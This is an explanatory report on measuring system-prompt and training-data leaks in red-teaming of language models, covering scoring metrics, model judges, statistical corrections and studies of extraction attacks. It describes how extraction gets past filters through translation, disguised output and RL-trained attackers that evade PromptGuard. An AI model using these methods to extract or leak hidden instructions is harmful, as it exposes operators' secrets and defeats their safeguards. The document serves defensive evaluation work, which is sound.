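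The choice of rule can greatly change the measured success rate. On a set of 153 role descriptions, Zhang and colleagues' attack on the model Llama-2-chat-7B succeeded 14.4% of the time under the strict rule and 76.5% under the looser one.

The looser rule uses ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers originally developed for grading summaries. It depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. If *L* is the length of that series, *T* the number of tokens in the true prompt and *R* the number in the reply, then:

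recall = *L* / *T*

precision = *L* / *R*

ROUGE-L F-score = 2*L* / (*T* + *R*)

The F-score, which papers often call simply "ROUGE-L", combines recall and precision. Zhang and colleagues' looser rule uses recall alone, which makes sense for leaks. Suppose the assistant recites a 200-token prompt in full in a 600-token reply. Recall is 100%, but the F-score is only 2 × 200 / (200 + 600), or 50%, because the other 400 tokens lower precision.

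Li and colleagues give an example in which ROUGE-L scores a text that reverses a prompt's meaning higher than one that preserves its content. The true prompt instructs an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and generate a summary of scheduled events. Text A keeps nearly all of that wording but instructs the agent to refuse to do each of these things, and it scores 84.00. Text B, a set of tagged fields that instruct the agent to retrieve future appointments from the calendar and produce a short overview, scores 27.27.

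A token count reproduces both scores. The true prompt has 22 tokens if "user's" counts as two. Text A has 28 tokens and contains 21 of the prompt's tokens in order, missing only "should", so its score is 2 × 21 / (22 + 28) = 0.84. Text B has 22 tokens and shares six with the prompt in order: "agent", "calendar", "and", "a", "of" and "schedule", which matches "scheduled" once the software removes word endings. Its score is 2 × 6 / (22 + 22) = 0.2727. Text A would also pass Zhang and colleagues' 90% rule, with a recall of 21/22, or 95%.

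Three other common measures rank the texts the same way. BLEU and METEOR also compare words and phrases, while BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of words, so synonyms can match.

| Measure | Text A (meaning reversed) | Text B (content preserved) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

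The example shows that a high score may come largely from shared filler words, but a single example can't show how often these measures give misleading scores for real extractions. Text A is also more useful than its label suggests, since an attacker who obtained it would learn that the agent reads calendars and summarises meetings.

Low scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues collected production prompts of more than 4,000 tokens. If a reply revealed one 40-token sentence from such a prompt, recall would be about 1%, even if that sentence contained the courier's key. A prompt leaked in translation may score close to zero, although anyone can translate it back.

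Zhang and colleagues showed that a leak can easily avoid text matching. They added a filter that blocked any reply sharing a run of five tokens with the prompt, and their original attack stopped working on all three models they name. They then asked models to disguise their output in a way the attacker could reverse. From Llama-2-chat-70B, the largest model they tried this on, they recovered between 68% and 80% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. They recovered almost none from the small model Alpaca-7B because it couldn't follow the instructions for disguising the text. If Larkfield used the same five-token test as both its filter and its evaluator, the evaluator would miss every leak that got past the filter, and the scan would report none.

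### Fidelity, functionality and adversarial utility

Li and colleagues propose judging an extraction in three ways, one of which is fidelity, the similarity between the extracted prompt and the real one. To measure fidelity, they favour methods that compare meaning across the whole text. They also add their own measure, structural keyword matching, which is the share of the prompt's important terms that the extraction recovers. These terms include the assistant's role, the concepts of its field, the names of its operations and the limits on its behaviour.

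These measures have weaknesses too. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the real prompt describes a stock-control bot for a warehouse. One extraction method recovered little more than the blank form that the bot fills in, yet it scored 82.91 for similarity of meaning, close to the 85.24 of a nearly complete reconstruction. Their keyword-matching scores were much further apart, at 42.85 and 100. However, the reconstruction that scored 100 also included duties that aren't in the real prompt, such as regulatory compliance. Keyword matching measures only how much of the real prompt is recovered, so invented content doesn't lower the score.

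Functionality measures whether the extracted prompt produces the same behaviour. The tester gives the same ordinary questions to a model with the real prompt and a model with the extracted one, then compares the answers. For agents that operate software, Li and colleagues also compare the actions. This measure suits a company worried about copycats, because a paraphrase that reproduces the service is as useful to a competitor as the original. The tester should also try the model with no system prompt, since two assistants built on the same model will answer many questions alike whatever their prompts contain.

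Adversarial utility is the gain in a later attack's success rate from using an extracted prompt. Measuring it fairly requires two attacks that differ only in whether they include that prompt. In Li and colleagues' chatbot test, the attack with the extracted prompt was also worded differently, so some of the difference in success rate may come from the wording.

These measures can give different results for the same leak. If Larkfield's assistant recites its whole prompt, fidelity is perfect, but adversarial utility may be zero when the refund tool's code enforces every limit. If the assistant reveals only the courier's key, fidelity and functionality will both be low, but the exact search for a canary will find the leak.

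### A model as judge

A second model, used as a judge, can classify each reply by whether it reveals something it shouldn't. Unlike a text search, the judge can detect a leak that has been paraphrased or translated, and it can distinguish a discussion of confidentiality from a disclosure.

Judges can also misread a reply that contains both a refusal and a leak. In a case that Brokman and colleagues describe, the target refused and then gave the forbidden information in the same reply. The judge detected the information but passed the reply, and its stated reason was that any refusal was enough. Such a judge could also pass an assistant that says "I can't share my instructions" and then summarises them.

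The same study describes a false alarm in Giskard's scanner, which uses a model to write the requirements for a valid reply. That model invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems. The target correctly refused a request for help with hacking, but the judge failed it for not meeting this requirement. PyRIT and Giskard prompt their judges to explain their verdicts, and Brokman and colleagues found these explanations useful for tracing errors.

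Invented prompts are the typical false alarm in leak testing. A model asked for its instructions may make some up, such as "You are Larkfield's friendly shopping assistant," which anyone could guess from the website. A judge that sees only the reply can't tell whether those instructions are real. Larkfield should give the judge the real prompt and ask which specific details the reply reveals.

The reply can also influence the judge. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues warn that material under review is untrusted input to the judging model, so an instruction inside it can change the verdict. This is a problem for leak tests because a leaked system prompt consists largely of instructions, and the judge might follow one instead of reporting the leak.

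### Checking an extraction without the real prompt

Unlike Larkfield, an outside researcher who tests the assistant doesn't know the prompt, so they may obtain a convincing set of instructions without knowing whether the model made them up.

Zhang and colleagues check whether an extracted prompt is real by extracting it many times and comparing the results. If the model is copying a real prompt, different requests should produce the same text, whereas invented prompts are more likely to vary. They wrote five requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They sent each request to the service in a fresh conversation, because a model that has already invented a prompt may repeat it later in the same conversation.

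To turn agreement between extractions into a number, they trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions from prompts they knew. The model learned to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contains, given the other extractions of the same prompt. For each new target, they averaged this estimate over different orderings of the other extractions and chose the extraction with the highest average. Precision, the share of extractions with an estimate above 90% that matched the prompt, exceeded 90% on every dataset for all the models they highlight except Alpaca-7B, for which it was 80%.

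On commercial chatbots, the researchers used a simpler version in which they asked for the prompt in several languages, translated the replies back into English and checked whether the translations agreed. Asking in other languages also got past filters that looked for the English text. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for instance, refused an English request but revealed its instructions in Japanese.

A test on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 shows the limits of using agreement between extractions to judge their accuracy. A version of the real prompt was already public, so Zhang and colleagues could compare it with their extraction. The two were similar, but the extraction lacked three sentences and had an extra one. Extractions in different languages all had the same differences, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the nine days between the two versions.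 That is plausible, but the model might also have skipped the same three sentences every time, which would have produced the same agreement.

Extractions can also agree because the model reliably recites a decoy instead of its real prompt. Li and colleagues put such dummy prompts in some of their test systems as a defence. Generic lines about being helpful are also weak evidence, because many models would write them anyway. Specific details, such as a £40 refund limit, are stronger evidence, and an outside researcher can try to confirm them through the assistant's behaviour.

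### Why most reported leaks may be false

Suppose Larkfield's scan makes 1,000 attempts and 20 of them produce real leaks. The evaluator catches 63% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. The 63% corresponds to the worst error rate that Brokman and colleagues found, a 37% miss rate for garak in 2024, while the 5% is an assumption. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
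|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 12.6 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Safe replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61.6 | 938.4 | 1,000 |

The scan flags about 62 leaks, of which about 13 are real. It gives a leak rate of 6.2% when the true rate is 2%, and it still misses about seven leaks. False alarms outnumber detected leaks because the scan wrongly flags 5% of the 980 non-leaks, or about 49, and correctly flags 63% of the 20 real leaks, or about 13.

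Larkfield's engineers can find the false alarms by reading all 62 flagged replies, which might take an afternoon. The misses are harder to find because they are scattered among 938 unflagged replies. If the engineers read 100 of those at random, they have about a 45% chance of seeing no leak.

### Correcting the leak rate

Reading every flagged reply is impractical when a scan produces thousands. A formula from medical statistics (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) can estimate the true leak rate instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

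Let θ be the true leak rate. Let *q*₁ be the evaluator's sensitivity, the share of real leaks that it flags, and *q*₀ its specificity, the share of safe replies that it passes. The reported rate *r* then combines correct flags and false alarms:

*r* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*r* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For Larkfield, *r* is 0.0616, *q*₀ is 0.95 and *q*₁ is 0.63. The numerator is 0.0116 and the denominator is 0.58, so θ is 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

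Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator's errors make the reported rate too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. With Larkfield's evaluator, the reported and true rates are equal at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.37), or about 12%. An assistant that leaked on half of all attempts would have a reported rate of only 34%.

They also hide improvements. If Larkfield rewrites its prompt and halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.2% to 5.6%, and a manager could easily conclude that the rewrite had achieved nothing.

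The correction requires *q*₁ and *q*₀, which Larkfield can estimate by having people label a sample of replies and comparing their labels with the evaluator's. These estimates are uncertain too. If the engineers label 100 leaks and 100 safe replies and find exactly the rates above, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 9%. The central estimate is right, but the interval is too wide to be very useful.

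Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Since nearly all the replies are safe, an error of one percentage point in *q*₀ changes the expected number of false alarms by about ten, half the number of real leaks. Larkfield should therefore spend most of its labelling effort on safe replies. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

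*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains when the correction becomes unreliable. The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags leaks and safe replies at the same rate. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies errors in the other numbers. Larkfield's evaluator has a *J* of 0.58, but if *J* were 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would become an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

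Comparing two models is riskier still. Labelling is expensive, so a tester may measure the evaluator's error rates on one model's replies and reuse them for another's. Suppose two assistants both leak 2% of the time, but the second often mentions company policy when it refuses, so the evaluator wrongly flags 8% of its safe replies, compared with 5% of the first's. The second assistant's reported leak rate is 9.1%. Correcting it with the first assistant's error rates gives 7.1%, so the second assistant appears to leak more than three times as often as the first.

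Fiedler found errors of this kind with real judges, though on exam questions rather than leaks. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. Lee and colleagues are right that the correction still works when the proportion of leaks changes, but only if the evaluator's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful for leak tests. An evaluator that compares text will catch most verbatim leaks and miss most translated ones, so *q*₁ falls when the attacker switches to translation.

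Another method, PPI++, worked better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts with the leak rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the evaluator's reported rates on the full scan and on that sample. It works better with a weak evaluator, but the labelled sample has to resemble the scan. Larkfield's sample doesn't, because 100 of its 200 replies are leaks. The evaluator flags 34% of replies in that sample and 6.2% in the full scan, so the simplest version of the method gives 50% + (6.2% − 34%), or about 22%, when the true rate is 2%. A random sample would avoid this problem, but 200 random replies would contain only about four leaks.

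### Repeated attempts

A leak rate means little without its unit. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a leak. The probability that one attempt causes none is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success (*p* = 2%), the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. A platform that sends each prompt ten times could therefore truthfully report that 2% of attempts succeeded or that 18% of prompts succeeded at least once. A buyer who sees 2% from one vendor and 18% from another might be looking at the same result.

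A low leak rate can still matter for a busy website. By the same formula, if one conversation in a thousand leaks, 5,000 conversations have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one leak.

### What a clean scan shows

Now suppose that a scan finds no leaks. The true rate could still be above zero, and the same formula gives an upper limit. If the rate is *p*, the probability of a clean scan is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

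(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 attempts with no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a scan of this size would find no leaks less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, Larkfield could expect about three leaks in every 1,000 similar attempts.

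This bound assumes that the evaluator catches every leak. If it catches only 63%, the bound rises to 3 / (0.63 × 1,000), or about 0.5%. The count *n* should exclude attempts that failed for technical reasons or that the provider blocked.

### When the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true of real scans. Larkfield's 1,000 attempts might be 100 prompts sent ten times each. If each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, so the scan amounts to 100 attempts and the upper bound is 3%, not 0.3%. If the 100 prompts are paraphrases of five basic requests, the scan may provide even less evidence.

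Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. If attempts come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group resemble one another, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results, then:

effective number of attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 attempts in groups of ten and ρ at 0.5, the effective number is 182 and the upper bound is about 1.6%. A clean scan can't provide an estimate of ρ, because every result is the same. Larkfield would need to estimate it from an earlier scan that found leaks, or calculate the bound for several plausible values.

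The same problem affects the formula for repeated attempts. If 2% of prompts always cause a leak and the rest never do, sending a randomly chosen prompt ten times has a 2% chance of causing a leak, not the 18% that the formula gives.

An adaptive attacker creates the opposite problem, because its chance of success can rise as it learns. Suppose the first 20 attempts each have a 0.1% chance, and the replies reveal a weakness that raises the chance to 20% for each of the next five. The probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.8⁵, or 68%. Using 0.1% for all 25 attempts would give 2.5%. A scan that finds no leaks with stored prompts therefore puts no upper limit on a persistent person's chance of success. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used an attacker that changed techniques and languages after refusals. When it couldn't obtain a model's code, they concluded only that the techniques they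 tried had failed.

Finally, the target can change. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that one model identifier may lead to different versions at different times. Larkfield will also edit its prompt and add documents to its store. If it has 1,000 clean attempts from before an update and 100 from after, the upper bound on the current assistant's leak rate is 3%, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

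## Controlled experiments on platforms and extraction methods

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the target and change one thing at a time, such as the platform or the attacker. They can also plant the secret themselves, so they can tell whether a reply reveals it. Experiments on whole platforms have so far shown more about evaluators than about leaks. The best evidence on leaks comes from experiments on individual methods for extracting system prompts and training data.

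### Four platforms in 2024

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu published what they believe was the first hands-on comparison of open-source platforms. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval (a Meta test suite that concentrates on insecure and malicious code) against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The tools supplied about 5,000 prompts, more than 70% of them from garak, and each tool's own evaluator scored the replies. The researchers then labelled 1,045 replies by hand to see how often the evaluators were wrong. They left out replies with ambiguous outcomes, so this check covered only the easier cases.

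The results cover the second half of 2024. All four target models now have successors, and the tools have changed a great deal but are still in use. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, along with Promptfoo, among the most widely adopted tools.

The platforms gave very different pictures of the same model. These are the shares of jailbreak prompts that each tool's evaluator counted as successful:

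| Platform | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Garak had a 55% success rate against GPT-4o, while Giskard had 8%. The weakest model was Mistral Small in PyRIT's results and Command R in those of the other three tools.

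Brokman and colleagues conclude that platforms built on stored prompts, such as garak, had the more effective attacks. The experiment can't really establish this, because the platforms differed in their goals and evaluators as well as in the source of their prompts. A platform with easy goals or a lenient evaluator will also report a high success rate.

The hand labels revealed errors in every tool's evaluator. Garak's was the worst, with a 26% margin of error in one category, which the researchers equate to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. In a CyberSecEval test, the target wrote code for hiding a criminal control server behind constantly changing addresses, and the evaluator passed it as safe. CyberSecEval doesn't output reasons for its verdicts, so the researchers couldn't find the cause of the mistake.

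Some of the published margins of error are too small to be credible. The margin for PyRIT's jailbreak prompts on Command R is 0.01%, but the team labelled only 120 replies to PyRIT's jailbreak prompts, so a single mistake would come to 0.8%. Some entries may be fractions rather than percentages, in which case 0.01 would mean 1%.

The study's conclusion that PyRIT had the most reliable evaluators depends on the unit. As printed, the simple average of each tool's eight margins is 8.1% for PyRIT and 8.8% for Giskard. If every figure below 1 is a fraction rather than a percentage, the averages become 12.3% and 11.2%, and Giskard's evaluators would be more reliable.

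The study's main drawback for leak testing is that it gives no leakage score. The researchers sorted about 35 kinds of attack into five categories to compare them. They put Giskard's information-disclosure test, which looks for personal data and credentials, in the "context and continuation" category with Giskard's tests for stereotypes, flattery and badly formatted output. Giskard's success rate for the whole category on GPT-4o was 26%, but the rate for disclosure alone could have been much higher or lower.

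The 37% error rate comes from the same category and doesn't measure missed leaks either. To check garak's evaluators in that category, the team labelled replies to two groups of tests, Goodside and Misleading. The Misleading tests check whether a model will support false claims.

Brokman and colleagues recommend that regulators set a minimum accuracy for evaluators. A platform would not count as testing for a type of vulnerability if its evaluator fell below the minimum for that type, however many prompts it sent. Applying this rule to leaks would require accuracy figures for each kind of leak test.

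### garak's evaluators in 2026

In the Fujitsu study *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested garak 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They collected about 23,000 replies to 25 categories of attack, then had different evaluators score the same replies, so any difference in the attack success rate came from the evaluator.

garak's default evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules, often disagreed with a judge running on the model Grok-4.1. In 22 of the 25 categories they disagreed on more than 5% of replies, and in six categories on more than half. The researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. Across the 22 categories, the default evaluators matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The study's first author also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, though one author's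 labels are a fairly thin check.

The averages conceal opposite results for different leak tests. The table shows how often each evaluator matched GPT-5.2:

| garak's name for the tests | What they look for | Default evaluator | Grok-4.1 | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak Replay | Memorised passages | 88% | 79% | 61% | 57% |
| Divergence | Training data that appears when a model must repeat itself endlessly | 37% | 100% | 98% | 76% |
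| XSS | Output that could carry private data to an outside server | 64% | 73% | 74% | 70% |

For Leak Replay, garak's default evaluator can compare the reply with the right answer. Judges without the answer, including GPT-5.2, have to rely on their memory of the text. GPT-5.2 received only the test's goal, the prompt and the reply. Some of its reference verdicts for this test may therefore be wrong, and the default evaluator may be more accurate than 88%.

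On Divergence, the default evaluator did far worse than any of the judges. A model can stop repeating a word without printing any training data, so a rule that checks only whether the repetition stopped would raise many false alarms, which may explain the 37%.

These results matter most to users of stored prompts, who tend to compare one scan with the next. If Larkfield sends the same list to the same model but updates garak between scans, a new evaluator could change the leak rate even though the assistant behaves as before. Larkfield could detect this by keeping the old replies and rescoring them with the new evaluator.

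Larkfield also has no reason to replace every rule with a judge. Erez and colleagues found that using Grok-4.1 for every evaluator added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14. Replacing only the evaluators that gained most from it raised accuracy to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 evaluators replaced and then fell, because fixed rules were better for some tests, including Leak Replay. None of the 22 categories tests for system prompt extraction, so the study doesn't show how accurately garak detects the leak that most concerns application developers.

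### Training an attacker to extract system prompts

Researchers who study prompt extraction usually build their own attackers instead of using a platform. PLeak (Hui et al., 2024) searches for an effective attack using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect a model's output. This search requires access to the model's internals. Raccoon (Wang et al., 2024), a benchmark, instead uses a stored set of known extraction attacks, sorted into 14 categories, and tries them on applications with and without defensive instructions.

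LeakAgent (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), first called PrivAgent, searches for new attacks as PLeak does but needs only the target's replies. Its attacker is a small open model, Llama 3 8B, trained by reinforcement learning. The reward depends on how closely each reply matches the real system prompt. Partial matches earn credit because an attacker rewarded only for perfect copies would fail nearly every time at first and learn nothing. Prompts that differ from earlier successes earn a bonus.

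The researchers trained the attacker on 88 publicly available system prompts and tested it on 58 others. For each target they kept the attacker's five best prompts. They compared these with three alternatives that also need only the target's replies:

- 11 handwritten prompts from earlier research
- PromptFuzz, which repeatedly alters existing attack prompts and keeps the versions that work
- GPT-4o as an attacker that revises its prompt after each reply

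The scores below measure word-by-word similarity to the real system prompt, where 1 is a perfect copy. Each score is the average across test prompts, using the best of repeated attempts for each prompt.

| Target | Handwritten | PromptFuzz | GPT-4o attacker | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
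| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

In Nie and colleagues' results, PromptFuzz beat LeakAgent on Llama 3.1 70B and nearly matched it on Claude 3 Haiku, although they write that LeakAgent did best on every model. LeakAgent also has an advantage because its training reward uses the same kind of similarity measure as the test. But LeakAgent still ranks first on five of the six models under ROUGE-L, an older measure of shared wording, so the choice of measure doesn't explain its whole lead.

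PLeak scored only about 0.1 on the three open models. Nie and colleagues point out that its developers had tested it on older, smaller models. An attack that depends on one model's internals may need a new search for each model.

The handwritten prompts recovered a substantial amount of text from every target, so a stored list of such prompts is a reasonable first test. But a low score on that list is weak evidence of safety, because LeakAgent scored twice as high as the handwritten prompts on GPT-4o mini.

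However, LeakAgent's five prompts were also a fixed list by the time of the test, so the experiment compares an old, general list with a new one tuned to a particular model. A platform's developers could run the training and distribute the resulting prompts, so users would not have to train anything. Training took no more than four to six hours, including testing. The developers would have to repeat it as models changed. They would also need several runs, because training sometimes failed depending on its random starting point, and testing a vulnerable model with a poorly trained attacker makes the model look safe.

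### Real applications and filters

Nie and colleagues also tried their prompts on 12 popular applications from OpenAI's GPT Store. They had no access to the real system prompts, so they reused the attacks that had worked on GPT-4o or, in the case of PLeak, on Llama 3.1 8B. They then repeated the test with PromptGuard, a Meta model that detects attack prompts, screening each message before it reached the application.

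| Method | Applications extracted | With PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 2 of 12 | 2 |
| Handwritten | 9 | 0 |
| PromptFuzz | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o attacker | 11 | 0 |
| LeakAgent | 12 | 12 |

Nie and colleagues suspect that PromptGuard had already seen the handwritten prompts or similar ones, and that PromptFuzz and the GPT-4o attacker hadn't changed them enough to evade it. If so, a platform using a public list of prompts would have reported that PromptGuard solved the problem, even though the filter had only learned to recognize that list. As with Larkfield's output filter, a second test with PromptGuard switched off would show how much an application relies on it.

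The success counts are somewhat uncertain because researchers from outside the project judged whether each extracted text was related to the application, a test that an invented prompt could pass. Still, the difference between 0 and 12 successes with the filter on is hard to explain by guesswork alone.

Nie and colleagues also used LeakAgent's prompts to train Llama 3.1 8B to refuse such attacks. A new round of attack training against the retrained model scored 0.06, down from 0.72. The GPT-4o attacker scored highest against it, at 0.16. A company that runs its own open model could do the same, but Larkfield can't retrain its provider's model and would have to pass the prompts on to the provider.

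### Extracting training data

In the same study, the researchers tested training-data extraction on OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, so they could search that text for matches to each reply. They allowed each method 20,000 queries.

A known attack that asks the model to repeat something forever produced matching text in 0.04% of queries, or about eight times. Another attack that sends a string of end-of-text markers succeeded in 0.1% of queries. LeakAgent reached 5.9%, counting the queries it used for training.

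LeakAgent's attacker was trained in two stages, first to look for passages the model seemed likely to reveal, then to extract more of them. The success rate was only 0.2% after the first stage, so most of the gain came from pursuing passages it had already found. The 5.9% of queries that succeeded (about 1,180) may therefore include many extractions of the same text. Nie and colleagues say that all the methods together recovered only a very small fraction of the training data.

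Because the rates are so low, a platform with stored prompts needs many attempts to find a leak reliably. At 0.1% per query, a scan of 100 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of finding anything, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't leak. LeakAgent's approach would be difficult for most customers to reproduce because the attacker's reward depends on a searchable copy of the training data, which the model's provider has but Larkfield doesn't.

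### Longer prompts and filtered outputs

Larkfield's prompt contains tool descriptions and refund rules, which make it longer and more structured than the public role descriptions in the LeakAgent tests. Li and colleagues examined whether extraction still works on such prompts. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts, some over 4,000 tokens. An existing attack became less accurate with each increase in complexity.

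They also imitated applications that show only a final answer, using software to remove the target's reasoning and the record of its tool calls. This weakened the attack too. Both findings come from one older attack on GPT-4o. Because the levels differ in more than length (the fourth adds defences such as decoy prompts), the experiment can't isolate the effect of length.

Li and colleagues designed their own method, ExtraHerO, for these conditions. It starts with a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, tools and rules, and queries the target about one part at a time. After each reply, a model compares the answers with the template and writes the next question to fill a gap. A separate check restarts the search when the target appears to be inventing material.

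They compared it with five earlier methods. Two use requests that anyone could store: one asks for the instructions directly, and the other supplies a likely opening and asks what follows. The other three, output2prompt, PRSA and T-GPS, reconstruct the prompt from the assistant's descriptions of itself. The scores are averages out of 100:

| Method | Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | Similarity of meaning | Key terms recovered |
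|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 18.3 | 49.8 | 16.5 |
| Supplied opening | 19.8 | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| output2prompt | 2.9 | 41.0 | 0.3 |
| PRSA | 8.7 | 62.6 | 4.8 |
| T-GPS | 9.1 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| ExtraHerO | 16.5 | 75.1 | 30.9 |

ExtraHerO recovered the most meaning and the most key terms, but both storable requests recovered more of the exact wording, and their results varied more. For direct requests, the wording score averaged 18 points with a standard deviation of 29, which suggests that a few attempts copied most of the prompt and many copied almost nothing. ExtraHerO's standard deviation was 12.

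The best method for Larkfield depends on the secret. A competitor could use a good paraphrase of the prompt, so ExtraHerO is the more relevant test for leaks of the refund rules and tool descriptions. The courier's key is useless unless every character is right, so a blunt request that occasionally produces a verbatim copy may be more likely to reveal it. A platform needs both kinds of test, and it should send its stored requests many times because they succeed so inconsistently.

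The gap was wider for agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. Li and colleagues placed the attack text on a web page for the agent to read, and the agent could leak its prompt only through what it typed. They tried the five earlier methods on six agents, and 24 of the 30 combinations recovered no key terms. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms, depending on the agent. PRSA's scores for two of the agents are identical on all six measures, which looks like a copying error. Even so, when testers never see an agent's raw replies, a clean result from stored chat prompts is weak evidence that the agent won't leak its prompt.

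A simple defence removed most of ExtraHerO's advantage. When Li and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to ignore requests for its instructions, the share of key terms that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. The share recovered by the supplied-opening request fell from 24.9% to 14.8%, slightly above ExtraHerO's. None of the attacks were adapted to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better. Without the defence, ExtraHerO also scored well above its 30.9% in the main comparison, so the size of its usual lead is uncertain.

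The study tested whether a stolen prompt helps later attacks. A follow-on injection against the chatbot succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt, 41% with output2prompt's version, and 77% with ExtraHerO's. Output2prompt had recovered almost none of the real prompt's key terms, so much of the increase probably comes from the different wording of the attacks that used an extracted prompt.

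### A stored library against evolving prompts

*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, compares a stored library of 279 prompts with an attacker that develops new prompts from old ones. The library's prompts come from hacking contests, a red-teaming competition and published research. The targets were three versions of a chatbot that Jannawar built around a locally hosted model. The first had basic safety instructions, the second had a system prompt hardened against injection, and the third added a document store to the hardened version.

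| | Basic | Hardened | Hardened, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful or possibly successful prompts, of 279 | 111 (39.8%) | 38 (13.6%) | 56 (20.1%) |
| Of the 52 prompts seeking sensitive data | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Generation of the evolving attacker's first "breakthrough" | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The percentages for the first two versions are too low because they are calculated over all 279 prompts, including 82 that attack a document store, which neither version had. Among the 197 relevant prompts, the rates are 56% and 19%. The third version's rate is hard to interpret because the recorded verdicts cover only 99 prompts. The thesis also describes many of its results as "expected", which makes it hard to tell measurements from predictions.

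Taken at face value, the library's results show that a better system prompt blocked about two-thirds of the successful attacks. Disguised or encoded prompts succeeded most often against the hardened version, with 9 successes in 25, compared with 8 in 25 for direct requests. Direct requests had succeeded slightly more often on the basic version. These differences are too small to establish much, but the library still found failures after the hardening.

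The evolving attacker starts with stored jailbreak prompts and scores the replies. GPT-4o then rewrites the best prompts to make the next generation. Jannawar concludes that this method can breach targets that resist every stored prompt. The three versions don't test that claim, because each had already failed against some of those prompts.

A "breakthrough" means a score of at least 0.85 on a formula that rewards replies for features such as length, avoiding refusal phrases and matching certain patterns, so it isn't a confirmed leak. A reply must match some of the patterns associated with leaks to reach 0.85, but these include words such as "password" and "instructions", which may appear in replies that reveal nothing secret. Each version had only one run. Two of the breakthroughs came in the fourth and fifth generations, although the thesis describes default settings that stop after three.

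A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts and the same evaluator. Five generations of 20 prompts make 100 attempts, and those after the first generation draw on earlier replies, which the library does not use. To test whether this feedback helps, Jannawar could have compared the evolved prompts with 100 random paraphrases of the same starting prompts, over many runs.

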